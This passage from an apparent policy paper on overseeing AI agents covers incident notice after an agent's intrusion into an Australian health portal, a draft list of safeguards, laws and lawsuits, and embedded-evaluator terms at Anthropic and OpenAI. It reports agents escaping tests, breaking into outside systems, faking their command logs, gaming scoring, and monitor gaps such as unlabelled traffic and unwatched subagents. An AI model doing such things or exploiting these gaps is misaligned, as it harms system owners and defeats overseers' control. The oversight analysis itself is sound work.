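|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI had not yet documented the intrusion | Searching each log soon after the run |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI had documented it but told nobody in Australia | A deadline for notice |
| 10 to 15 September | 5 days | Services Australia, which runs the portal, found the email, confirmed the fault and took the portal offline | Notice to a contact who is on duty |
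| 15 to 24 September | 9 days | Officials briefed ministers and prepared an announcement | A separate deadline for publication |

If OpenAI had been required to notify Services Australia within 72 hours of documenting the intrusion, the agency would have heard by 15 August, 26 days sooner. It needed that time to fix the fault. From at least 12 August until 15 September, the portal stayed online while OpenAI knew of a fault that let outsiders send commands to a government server. Anyone else could have found it. That exposure is a stronger reason for a deadline than the damage the agent did, which was small.

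Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the wait for notice. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. That concern is fair, because a vague warning can send a small organisation's only technician looking for a problem that doesn't exist. But Kwon concluded that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". A minimum standard can address both points with a bare notice first and a full account later.

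The deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days, which were the longest part. It could have lengthened them, because a developer whose deadline runs from the discovery of an incident has a reason not to look for one. The minimum therefore needs a second deadline that runs from the end of the run. Suppose OpenAI had been required to search each log with software within seven days for signs that an agent had got past a block. With another 72 hours allowed for notice, Services Australia would have heard by 29 June, provided the software recognised what the agent had done. Having people read a random 1% of runs would be a weak substitute. If one run in 1,000 goes wrong, the developer in the agent case has about one bad run a week, and people reading ten runs a week would see one roughly every two years.

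Kwon also agreed that the intrusion might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. OpenAI found it by going back through old runs, so logs were the only reason anyone knew about it.

The email went to an address for public tip-offs at 2.42 in the morning, and nobody read it until the next afternoon. Sending it would still have satisfied a duty to "notify". Later, an official at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. A victim may have good reason to want a few days for repairs before the public is told, so the minimum should set separate deadlines for telling the victim and telling the public.

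### What the developer is owed

The due process cases support imposing duties on the reviewer as well as the developer, so the minimum should cover both. Events in the United States in 2026 show the consequences of giving a reviewer no written duties.

In June, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a review in which developers give the government access to new models for up to thirty days before release. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a process that ran for eight weeks without published criteria or defined timelines. In that time, the government shut down Anthropic's most capable models for nineteen days through an export control order, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks. About 100 organisations had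 approved access, and nobody outside the government knew how it had chosen them. The White House then said it would keep the finished framework secret. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI companies objected.

De Mooy, a policy consultant, accepts that governments may reasonably review such models before release. She complains that a developer can't challenge a decision it doesn't understand, a difficulty Mustafa Ait Idir also faced at Guantánamo. She asks for published thresholds, a maximum review period, a decision chosen from a fixed set of outcomes and explained in writing, and an appeal to another authority.

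Under export controls, the government has for decades published the threshold (the length of an encryption key, for instance) while keeping its methods of assessment classified. De Mooy uses this example to answer the objection that publishing the criteria would help developers to game them and hostile states to learn what the government fears. The overseer in the agent case can likewise tell the developer that any agent able to submit forms on other people's websites needs permission, without revealing which websites it will use in a test.

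Her proposal for what happens when time runs out is harder to accept. She would let the developer release the model unless the government invokes a defined legal power and states its basis. That seems right for a review with no clear statutory authority, since otherwise the government could block a release by not responding. For the unattended agent, it would bring back approval by default, most often for the hardest applications, because they take longest to examine. A better default is to send the application to the appeal body, which must decide within a short fixed time, so the developer is still sure of an answer.

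Emergencies need different treatment, because an overseer may have to stop the agent before it can explain itself. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would let senior officials halt a dangerous activity at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would then have to find substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under that rule, the government would have had to go to court over Anthropic's models by the third of the nineteen days. In *Mathews*, the Supreme Court also allowed the government to act first and hold a hearing later, though with a much longer wait for the hearing.

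### A floor for the unattended agent

The draft below applies the tests to the agent case. Its deadlines and periods are illustrative.

1. Limits. Before the first run, the developer writes down which tools the agent may use, what it may do on other people's systems, what it must never do and how many runs may be in progress at once. Software that the agent cannot change enforces these limits. The agent has no access to payment systems.
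2. Logs. The developer records every message, form, login attempt and program, in a store that the agent cannot alter, and keeps the records for two years. Within seven days of a run's end, software searches its log for the events listed in step 5.
3. Stop control. Whenever runs are in progress, a named person is on duty who can stop all of them without asking anyone. That person tries the control on a live run at the start of each shift and records the result.
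4. Notice to the overseer. The developer tells the overseer before the first run, and again before it changes the model, the tools or the limits.
5. Notice to outsiders. The developer notifies the affected person or organisation within 72 hours of an alert, complaint or log search indicating that the agent got past a block, used a credential that nobody had given it, exposed private information, changed or posted something without permission, or made a false statement to someone outside. The notice says what happened, when, how to close any hole and whom to call. A fuller account follows within 30 days. The overseer receives copies of both and passes them on if the developer cannot find a contact.
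6. Reasons. Before the first run, the developer writes down whom the agent could harm and why it believes the limits are enough. The overseer decides within 30 days, in writing, and gives its reasons.
7. Appeal. The developer may appeal against a refusal, a condition or a missed deadline to a body independent of the overseer. An outsider who reports harm and is dissatisfied with the developer's answer may ask the overseer to review it, and the overseer must reply with reasons.
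8. Staff. Anyone working for the developer may report a problem directly to the overseer. No contract may forbid it, and the developer must explain in writing any dismissal or demotion within a year of a report.
9. Additions. The overseer may require further steps. Completing this list does not show that the developer took enough care.

About six runs start every hour, so staff who had to test the stop control before each one would soon do it without paying attention. With eight-hour shifts, testing it at each shift change would mean about 21 tests a week.

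The events listed in step 5 are based on what agents did in 2026. They include the Medicare portal, the false murder tip in Philadelphia and the thousands of posts on the German wiki. A definition limited to "hacking" would not have fully captured any of these. The list leaves out ordinary visits to public pages so that the developer wouldn't send 200,000 notices a week. It will still be wrong somewhere, and the overseer should expect to change it before any other part of the floor.

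Step 7 lets outsiders ask for a review, which a list copied from the courts would not. They still get less than the developer does, because an outsider who never hears of the agent can't ask. Step 5 is meant to make such cases rarer.

The floor doesn't cover how good the monitoring must be, how the developer should test the model, or how it should separate the agent from its own internal systems. The developer has to satisfy the overseer on these points under the flexible standard, starting with the written reasons in step 6.

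### Existing laws and proposals

By November 2026, three American states and the European Union had passed laws on frontier AI safety. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing, sums up the state laws as requiring transparency plans, reports of critical incidents and, in Illinois, safety audits. Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act.

President Trump and executives of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The accord sets out four layers of checking inside and around each company, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. The accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments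 into law.

ARI's blueprint would require the government to set minimum standards for safety frameworks, the documents in which developers say how they assess and limit risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published a blueprint for federal legislation too. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and it has set a timetable for publishing its own incidents.

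| Instrument | Steps required | Binding? | Start date | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Published safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports within 15 days (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger), staff protection | Yes | 1 January 2026 | State attorney general |
| New York, RAISE Act | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Yes | 1 January 2027 | State attorney general |
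| Illinois, SB 315 | Safety framework, safety audits | Yes | Enacted by October 2026 | State authorities |
| EU AI Act (most capable models) | Model testing, risk reduction, cybersecurity, reports of serious incidents | Yes | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Safety framework, report on each model, incident reports within 2 to 15 days depending on severity | No, but following it helps to show compliance with the Act | Published July 2025 | AI Office, through the Act |
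| White House Accord | Internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, a board committee | No | 29 September 2026 | Nobody |
| ARI's proposal | Frameworks that meet federal standards, government examinations, a named officer, incident reports, staff protection | It would be | Not law | A federal regulator |
| OpenAI's timetable | Publication of incidents within 6 or 12 business days | No | September 2026 | OpenAI |

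Much of the draft minimum already appears somewhere in this table. Written frameworks and incident reports are common, and a developer that complies with SB 53 would find steps 6 and 8 familiar.

The largest gap is that the laws in California, New York and the EU require developers to report incidents to an authority, but not to tell a system's owner that the developer's agent entered it. The thresholds for reporting are also high. SB 53 was written with catastrophes in mind, and a loss of control over a model must generally cause death or bodily injury to count as a critical incident. The Medicare intrusion probably wouldn't have qualified, and the false tip to the Philadelphia police almost certainly wouldn't have. Legislators wanted to know about the worst dangers without overwhelming an agency with minor reports. But the overseer in the agent case also needs reports of minor incidents,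 because they are its only early evidence of how the agent fails.

Size thresholds leave another gap. ARI would cover only developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. That exempts small firms, but it would also miss a company that buys access to someone else's model and lets it work unattended for days. The draft floor applies to the deployment, so it covers whoever runs the agent.

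The named officer in ARI's blueprint is also different from the person in step 3, and a large developer needs both. The officer is responsible for maintaining the framework and carrying it out, and may not work weekends, so someone else has to be available at any hour to fill the role in step 3.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Where no specific duty applies, a government can still use general law after harm has occurred. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two broad laws against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and against public nuisances (activities that endanger a community).

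The state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had left the test environment. It also alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models under strict control while failing to follow its own internal policies. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* adds the claim that the company allowed agents to enter other people's systems without authorisation. The complaint accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports an allegation that the company discouraged employees from speaking up about safety.

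OpenAI told NPR that the state seemed to be singling it out for a problem that all the leading AI companies have identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports since July, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. It had earlier called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). No court has ruled on the dispute.

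OpenAI is right that other developers have had similar trouble. Four days before the state sued, a group of non-profits brought a separate case under the same business practices law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) includes allegations about other companies' agents, including that one got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. Whether this helps OpenAI depends on the kind of duty the law imposes. A court deciding whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate may well consider what comparable companies did, but if the law had required a log search within seven days, the other companies' failures would not be a defense.

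The parties also disagree about who should pay for protection. According to the complaint, people who use the internet shouldn't have to pay to defend themselves against AI companies' experiments. Kwon suggested to the Australian inquiry that organisations there should invest more in protecting their websites, partly because criminals will use agents deliberately. He has a point about the Medicare portal, which was an outdated system with a fault he called "not super-sophisticated". But the teacher with the chemistry wiki can't hire a security team, and only the developer knows when its agents are running.

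The suit also shows how slowly general law produces information that a floor would have required from the start. Four months after the attack, the state still didn't have a full list of incidents and was asking a court for help. OpenAI had told the attorney general that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but hadn't given detailed information about all of them. If steps 2, 4 and 5 of the draft floor had applied and been extended to cover tests, an overseer would have received a notice for each incident that affected an outsider.

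The penalties are hard to predict. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, they would owe $400,000, less than the company was spending each day on its review of old logs. A court could count differently, for example by treating every misleading statement as a violation, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The threat of penalties therefore gives a developer little guidance in planning its next test.

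### When a minimum becomes a maximum

Critics of fixed minimums worry that developers will do what is on the list and stop. When a safety team wants money for a better monitor, managers can reply that the law doesn't require one. The overseer's staff may also stop asking for more, because checking off nine steps is easier than arguing about the quality of a test. And if a court accepts compliance as a defence, a developer can protect itself from liability by doing only the minimum.

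Under Step 9, completing the list doesn't prove to a court that enough care was taken. The step also gives the overseer express power to add steps, a power that *Vermont Yankee* suggests it will need. Neither provision can make a tired inspector curious. That requires a flexible duty alongside the minimum, and someone with the time to enforce it.

Under ARI, the regulator would raise the minimum standards in regular cycles. It would consider what developers have already shown to be feasible, but could require more. If a developer demonstrates a stronger safeguard, the regulator could require it of everyone in the next cycle. Some developers would like that, since it forces rivals to match their spending. Others might hide a promising safeguard to avoid being required to use it, so the regulator would learn less.

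ARI's standards could also never fall below a level already set. Developers could change their techniques, but the public's margin of safety would have to be at least as large as before. This rule stops companies from quietly weakening their promises. But when a deployment has no precedent, nobody can measure the margin yet, so a useless step might survive for years because no one can prove that dropping it is safe. Even without such a rule, welfare hearings changed little in four decades. The overseer in the agent case should be able to remove steps as well as add them, as long as it publishes its reasons and the records it relied on.

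The complaint about paperwork is easier to test. An inspector can check whether a stop control works, which a form can't show, by arriving unannounced, asking the person on duty to stop a run and timing how long it takes. The overseer can also set up a website with a locked page, give the agent the address as part of an ordinary task and see whether it breaks in. If it does, the developer has at most ten days to find the event in the log and send a notice. If no notice arrives by then, the log search or the notice has failed, even if the developer's paperwork is in order. If the agent doesn't break in, the result means little, because a model that recognises the trap may behave better than usual.

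Some developers will still do only the minimum. That would be a loss if a company had been doing more, so the overseer should compare each developer's safeguards before and after the minimum takes effect. But the nine steps are an improvement for a company that kept no usable logs and told nobody when its agents broke into something, and outsiders have more to fear from a company like that.

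## Agreeing what outside evaluators may see and publish

An inspector who visits the agent developer for an afternoon can time how long the person on duty takes to stop a run. Checking whether the monitoring software misses some runs takes longer, because someone has to read its code, question the engineers who built it and return when they change it. This can be done by an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to its internal systems, records and staff.

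In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began hosting embedded evaluators under standing programmes. No regulator had set terms for them, so each company negotiated its own. Researchers and evaluators had by then published the minimum terms they considered credible, so the negotiated terms can be compared with those minimums to see how many the companies accepted voluntarily.

### What tests from outside miss

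Outside assessors have mostly worked by sending tasks over the internet to a model that was nearly ready for release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside assessments of areas including deception, hacking skill and long unattended work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit, has carried out many of these tests, sometimes on restrictive terms. It needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before it could publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026).

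Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), writing for the non-profit research organisation GovAI, argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that tests limited to sending prompts to a finished model reveal little about how a developer trains its models or uses them internally. In their best example, a METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 trying to defeat the software Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. The software watched only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and changing one setting removed the label. It also missed subagents, which an agent starts to hand over part of its work. Someone running only prompt-based tests would have had no reason to suspect either fault. Anthropic fixed the subagent fault within 24 hours of METR finding it.

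A developer's own statistics can conceal gaps in its monitoring. OpenAI has reported that its monitoring misses less than 0.1% of internal traffic. But the monitors that read a model's written reasoning did not run on the hacking tests from which agents attacked Hugging Face in July. A small share of traffic can account for most of the danger, so an assessor needs to know which runs the developer did not monitor, as well as how many.

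Training poses a different problem, because a tendency can appear partway through and later stop showing. Charnock and colleagues cite research on o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025. During one stage of its training, o3 went from remarking that it might be in a test in 2% of cases to doing so in over 20%. If a model then learns to leave out such remarks, a test of the final version won't detect them. An assessor with copies saved earlier in training could find the remarks and look for the cause. Models that a company never releases may get no outside testing, since a planned release usually prompts it.

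A developer could build a copy of its internal systems for outside assessors to test remotely. They would have to trust that the copy matched the original, and the copy would go out of date whenever the developer changed a tool or a permission. Remote access also creates a risk of theft. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models, although it believed they had not accessed anything sensitive. Assessors who work on site can instead use company laptops that never leave the building.

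Outside evaluators will also see more of the company's secrets, including some they weren't looking for. A developer can reasonably worry that an evaluator will take a job with a competitor. Banking regulators have a similar problem, and American law makes certain senior bank examiners wait a year before they accept paid work from an institution they supervised.

### Seven questions to settle first

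Charnock and colleagues list seven questions that a developer and an assessor should settle before work begins. In the table, "alignment" means whether a model keeps to the aims its developers intended.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Monitoring of internal agents, security limits on them, model alignment, other subjects | At least the three named subjects |
| Information gathering | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the access that employees doing similar work have |
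| Duration | Fixed, flexible, continuous | Continuous |
| Timing | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after set events, unannounced | Continuous work, plus targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| Terms of engagement | Access rights, handling of secrets, independence, legal protection | Agree all four in advance |
| Disclosure | Nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redactions and a public reply from the developer |
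| Escalation | No set route, a senior safety employee, the board or a similar body, a government body | The senior employee, then the board, with a government route added later |

The recommendation on access is easy to check because it compares the outside assessor's access with that of the developer's own risk assessors, which the developer already knows. People could disagree at length about whether access is "sufficient". If the developer refuses a request, it should give the assessor a specific reason. Access to staff matters because engineers often know about weaknesses that nobody wrote down. An assessor can also check a manager's official account with the person who runs the system.

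The argument for continuous evaluation is that findings go out of date. In the agent case, the developer replaces its model every three months, so a six-week review would cover less than half the life of one version. Other industries already pay for permanent on-site oversight. The American nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, also stations staff at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. However, people who share an office for years may become reluctant to criticise one another. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating the assessors or having colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings. With rotation, each new assessor has to learn the developer's systems, and few people are qualified to do the job.

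Where continuous work isn't yet possible, they would accept periodic reviews of flexible length, with extra reviews after serious events. They are less enthusiastic about surprise visits, which would show how a company operates on an ordinary day but are hard to combine with vetting, supervised rooms and company laptops.

If reports on the unattended agent were published quarterly, each would come out at about the time the developer retired the version it described. The assessor would need to tell the overseer about serious findings privately as soon as it had them, and the full report could be published later.

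Charnock and colleagues point out that METR's report on its March work describes no agreed escalation route if Anthropic declined to fix a fault. They want a route that can eventually lead to a government body, but concede that this may be hard to set up while participation is voluntary, because developers might refuse to take part.

### The Forum's five conditions

On 18 September, six days after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit embedded evaluators, an open letter set out what would make the work credible. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has more than 100 signatories, among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Its conditions are:

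1. Independence. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. The developer doesn't own or govern them, has no other significant business with them and never makes payment depend on what they find.
2. Several viewpoints. Each developer admits more than one organisation, with different expertise, and lets them say where their conclusions differ.
3. Transparency. Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak directly to the developer's board. Redactions are limited in time and protect only intellectual property, customers, privacy, security and public safety.
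4. Protection from retaliation. The developer can't punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions through lawsuits or loss of funding.
5. Access equal to that of senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff, but with exceptions for the sensitive data of customers and other third parties.

Most of this overlaps with GovAI's recommendations, but two people who worked on the GovAI paper, Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper, also signed the letter, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be between unconnected groups. Several signatories work for organisations that hoped to get access themselves. They know what access an assessor needs, but they have an interest in asking for a lot.

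The conditions are less precise than a minimum standard should be. People applying them could agree on whether a developer owns an evaluator, but they might differ over what counts as "meaningfully independent" or a "critical" interest in intellectual property. The Forum accepts that the conditions need to be standardised and enforced, and cites AEF-1, a standard set of terms for outside evaluations, as an example. It names METR, Transluce and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, as early adopters.

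METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which the Forum cites as an early use of AEF-1, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It opens with a statement that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement takes almost no effort to include and helps readers judge how far to trust the rest of the report. Charnock and colleagues note that readers still can't tell where all the gaps are, because METR did not mark every omission.

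### The terms that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. It gave up any veto over METR's findings. The letter, the press reports and METR's own proposals may all have helped, but nothing public shows which did.

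On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive their developers, and Goodfire is a company that analyses what happens inside a model as it works. ITPro reports that OpenAI linked the programme to its promises under the White House Accord. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, quotes the announcements at length and includes many of the detailed terms. In the table, a dash means that neither press accounts nor the quoted announcements give definite information.

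| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and METR | OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI and Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six | Six | — | — | — |
| Length | Ongoing, under Anthropic's pledge | Four months | — | Six weeks, then about eight more intended in early 2027 | — |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Samples from one large training run | Selected models, alignment tests and their results | "Deep access" to models and systems |
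| Choice of interviewees | Staff encouraged to share information | OpenAI | — | OpenAI | — |
| Payment | None, but free use of models | — | None, but free use of models | — | — |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, open to public challenge | Confidential information, but not findings merely for being unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Confidential information |
| Publication | No veto | Two reports | After redaction | No results on internal-only models | Selected lessons and findings |
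| Escalation | No route reported | No route reported | No route reported | No route reported | No route reported |

Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models from METR. It encourages its employees to talk to METR's staff as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that the company also requires evaluators to be independent, for example by holding no shares in Anthropic and taking no funding from it.

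Only METR has received these terms. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is in that tier and is checking what Anthropic has written about chemical and biological weapons.

Of the outside evaluators at OpenAI, Apollo has the most detailed terms. It can't publish an employee's statement unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, and readers can at least learn that the company refused. But it works badly for the most useful kind of interview, in which an engineer describes a weakness that appears in no document, because Apollo may have no other way to prove it.

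Judged by these reported terms, the agreements compare with the Forum's conditions as follows:

| Condition | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and METR | OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI and Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Met | Partly | Partly | Partly | Doubtful |
| Several viewpoints | Partly, as other evaluators have less access | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Transparency | Mostly | Partly | Unclear | Partly | Unclear |
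| Protection from retaliation | Partly, through outside funding | Unclear | Partly, through outside funding | Unclear | Unclear |
| Employee-level access | Nearly | Not met | Not met | Not met | Unclear |

Anthropic's agreement falls slightly short on access because METR can't see the model architecture, and the Forum's exceptions cover customers and third parties but not architecture. If Anthropic's own risk assessors can't see it either, METR has the equal access that the Forum asked for. OpenAI does better on the number of organisations. It uses four, which makes one assessor's blind spot less likely to go unnoticed.

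The agreements differ most in scope. METR can publish on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. At OpenAI, its first task is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run. The scope of a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, is not yet agreed. METR had proposed a much broader survey, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it agreed to less. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

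The head of Transluce, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity. Two months later, his organisation accepted terms below the letter's minimum. Six weeks of limited access may be better than none, so this isn't necessarily inconsistent. But it shows why evaluators can't maintain minimum terms by themselves. If one holds out for the full conditions, the developer can choose another or do without.

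### What assessors found in 2026

METR had little time to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and its investigation shows how much access matters. OpenAI first offered two days on site, then agreed to further visits that brought the total to six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, did the work. They could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data.

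Charnock and colleagues put the material at about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and 1.2 million message-board entries. Reading every transcript during eight-hour days on site would have left the three researchers less than seven minutes for each and no time for the messages. They gave much of the reading to AI agents, which used about $400,000 worth of computing. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that these agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

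The team still learned things that OpenAI's customers and victims could not have found out. One of the agents' main motives was to understand how the test scored them. Around 10% of their activity was missing from the transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed, the team found signs of agents faking the record of their own commands.

That last finding shows a weakness in the draft floor for the unattended agent. Step 2 requires a log that the agent cannot alter, but this doesn't help if the agent can write false entries to it. The developer should also record traffic where it leaves the company's network, and the assessor should compare the two records.

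Over three weeks in July and August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they discovered a trick agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The researchers had agreed not to reveal what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI said it had patched the faults in its working safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this, so outsiders have only the company's word for the most important part of the result.

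### A study with most of its evidence removed

In its longest investigation, which ran for 11 weeks from 12 August to 29 October, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It reported on 5 November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with considerable uncertainty.

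Part of this was visible only from inside Anthropic. The company had already published an estimate of 1.7 times, based on its own index of test scores. METR got 1.9 with the same index because it could include several models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October.

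Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. It used that right on most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say that important material was missing. It wrote that the public would have to rely on its judgment more than was ideal. For example, METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this. Readers can't form their own view, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible obstacles, as thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

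Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially valuable and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He also said the study was separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic had promised, so the study's terms don't show how the October agreement will work.

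McCandlish has a good reason for keeping the details from rival developers, but it doesn't apply to an overseer bound to secrecy. METR's researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to interpret the evidence, and that is when a second expert reader is most useful. A developer might object that governments leak and that courts can order them to hand over documents. The overseer can reduce that risk by reading the full report on the developer's premises and taking away only its own notes.

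### The dispute over employee-like access

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that embedded evaluators would have "employee-like access". Critics say the November terms break that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read staff messages on Slack. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an engineer with a complaint about a manager is unlikely to start one.

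Mother Jones adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the assessment teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms the magazine cites come largely from OpenAI's and the assessors' own announcements.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said assessors would have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Assessors may also ask to speak to people who are not on the list. OpenAI said that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns.

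OpenAI didn't need an industry standard to keep Altman's promise, because it knows what access its own employees have. No official standard exists, and the Forum says that much more work is necessary. A gradual start does make sense for a company that has never let outsiders read its training records. The planned second stage with Transluce, which would add more models and information about release decisions, will be some evidence of whether access deepens.

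The argument became more bitter because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been the outside evaluators' technical contact, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, said that in the week he left he had watched outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access, and had asked colleagues why the auditors needed to bargain at all.

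OpenAI's account is available only secondhand. According to thezvi, the stated reason for the dismissals was some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside collaboration on safety. Both accounts could be true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule and still be right that the company is retreating from a promise. The public can't tell whether the researchers shared a trade secret or a safety problem, which is the most important question. Either way, other employees may now hesitate to tell an assessor anything useful.

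Step 8 of the draft floor would have helped only partly, because it covers dismissals that follow a report to the overseer but not those that follow a conversation with an assessor. The overseer should extend it to cover both.

### Who pays the assessors

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In the six months to August 2026 it raised commitments of about $71 million. It can therefore risk annoying a developer, but it still relies partly on AI companies, which give it access to their models and free use of them. The $400,000 of computing in the Hugging Face investigation suggests how much such gifts can be worth. A developer could also punish METR without affecting its budget, by not inviting it back.

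Goodfire's position is more awkward. Its work is meant mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks it resembles contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence, but the possibility of another offer gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

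Donations can't pay for every assessment if dozens of developers want to run unattended agents. The overseer could charge each developer a fee, choose the assessor itself and pay the same amount whatever the assessor finds, so the developer couldn't reward a friendly report. The developer should be able to object to an assessor who works for a competitor, as long as it gives its reasons in writing.

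### Terms for the unattended agent

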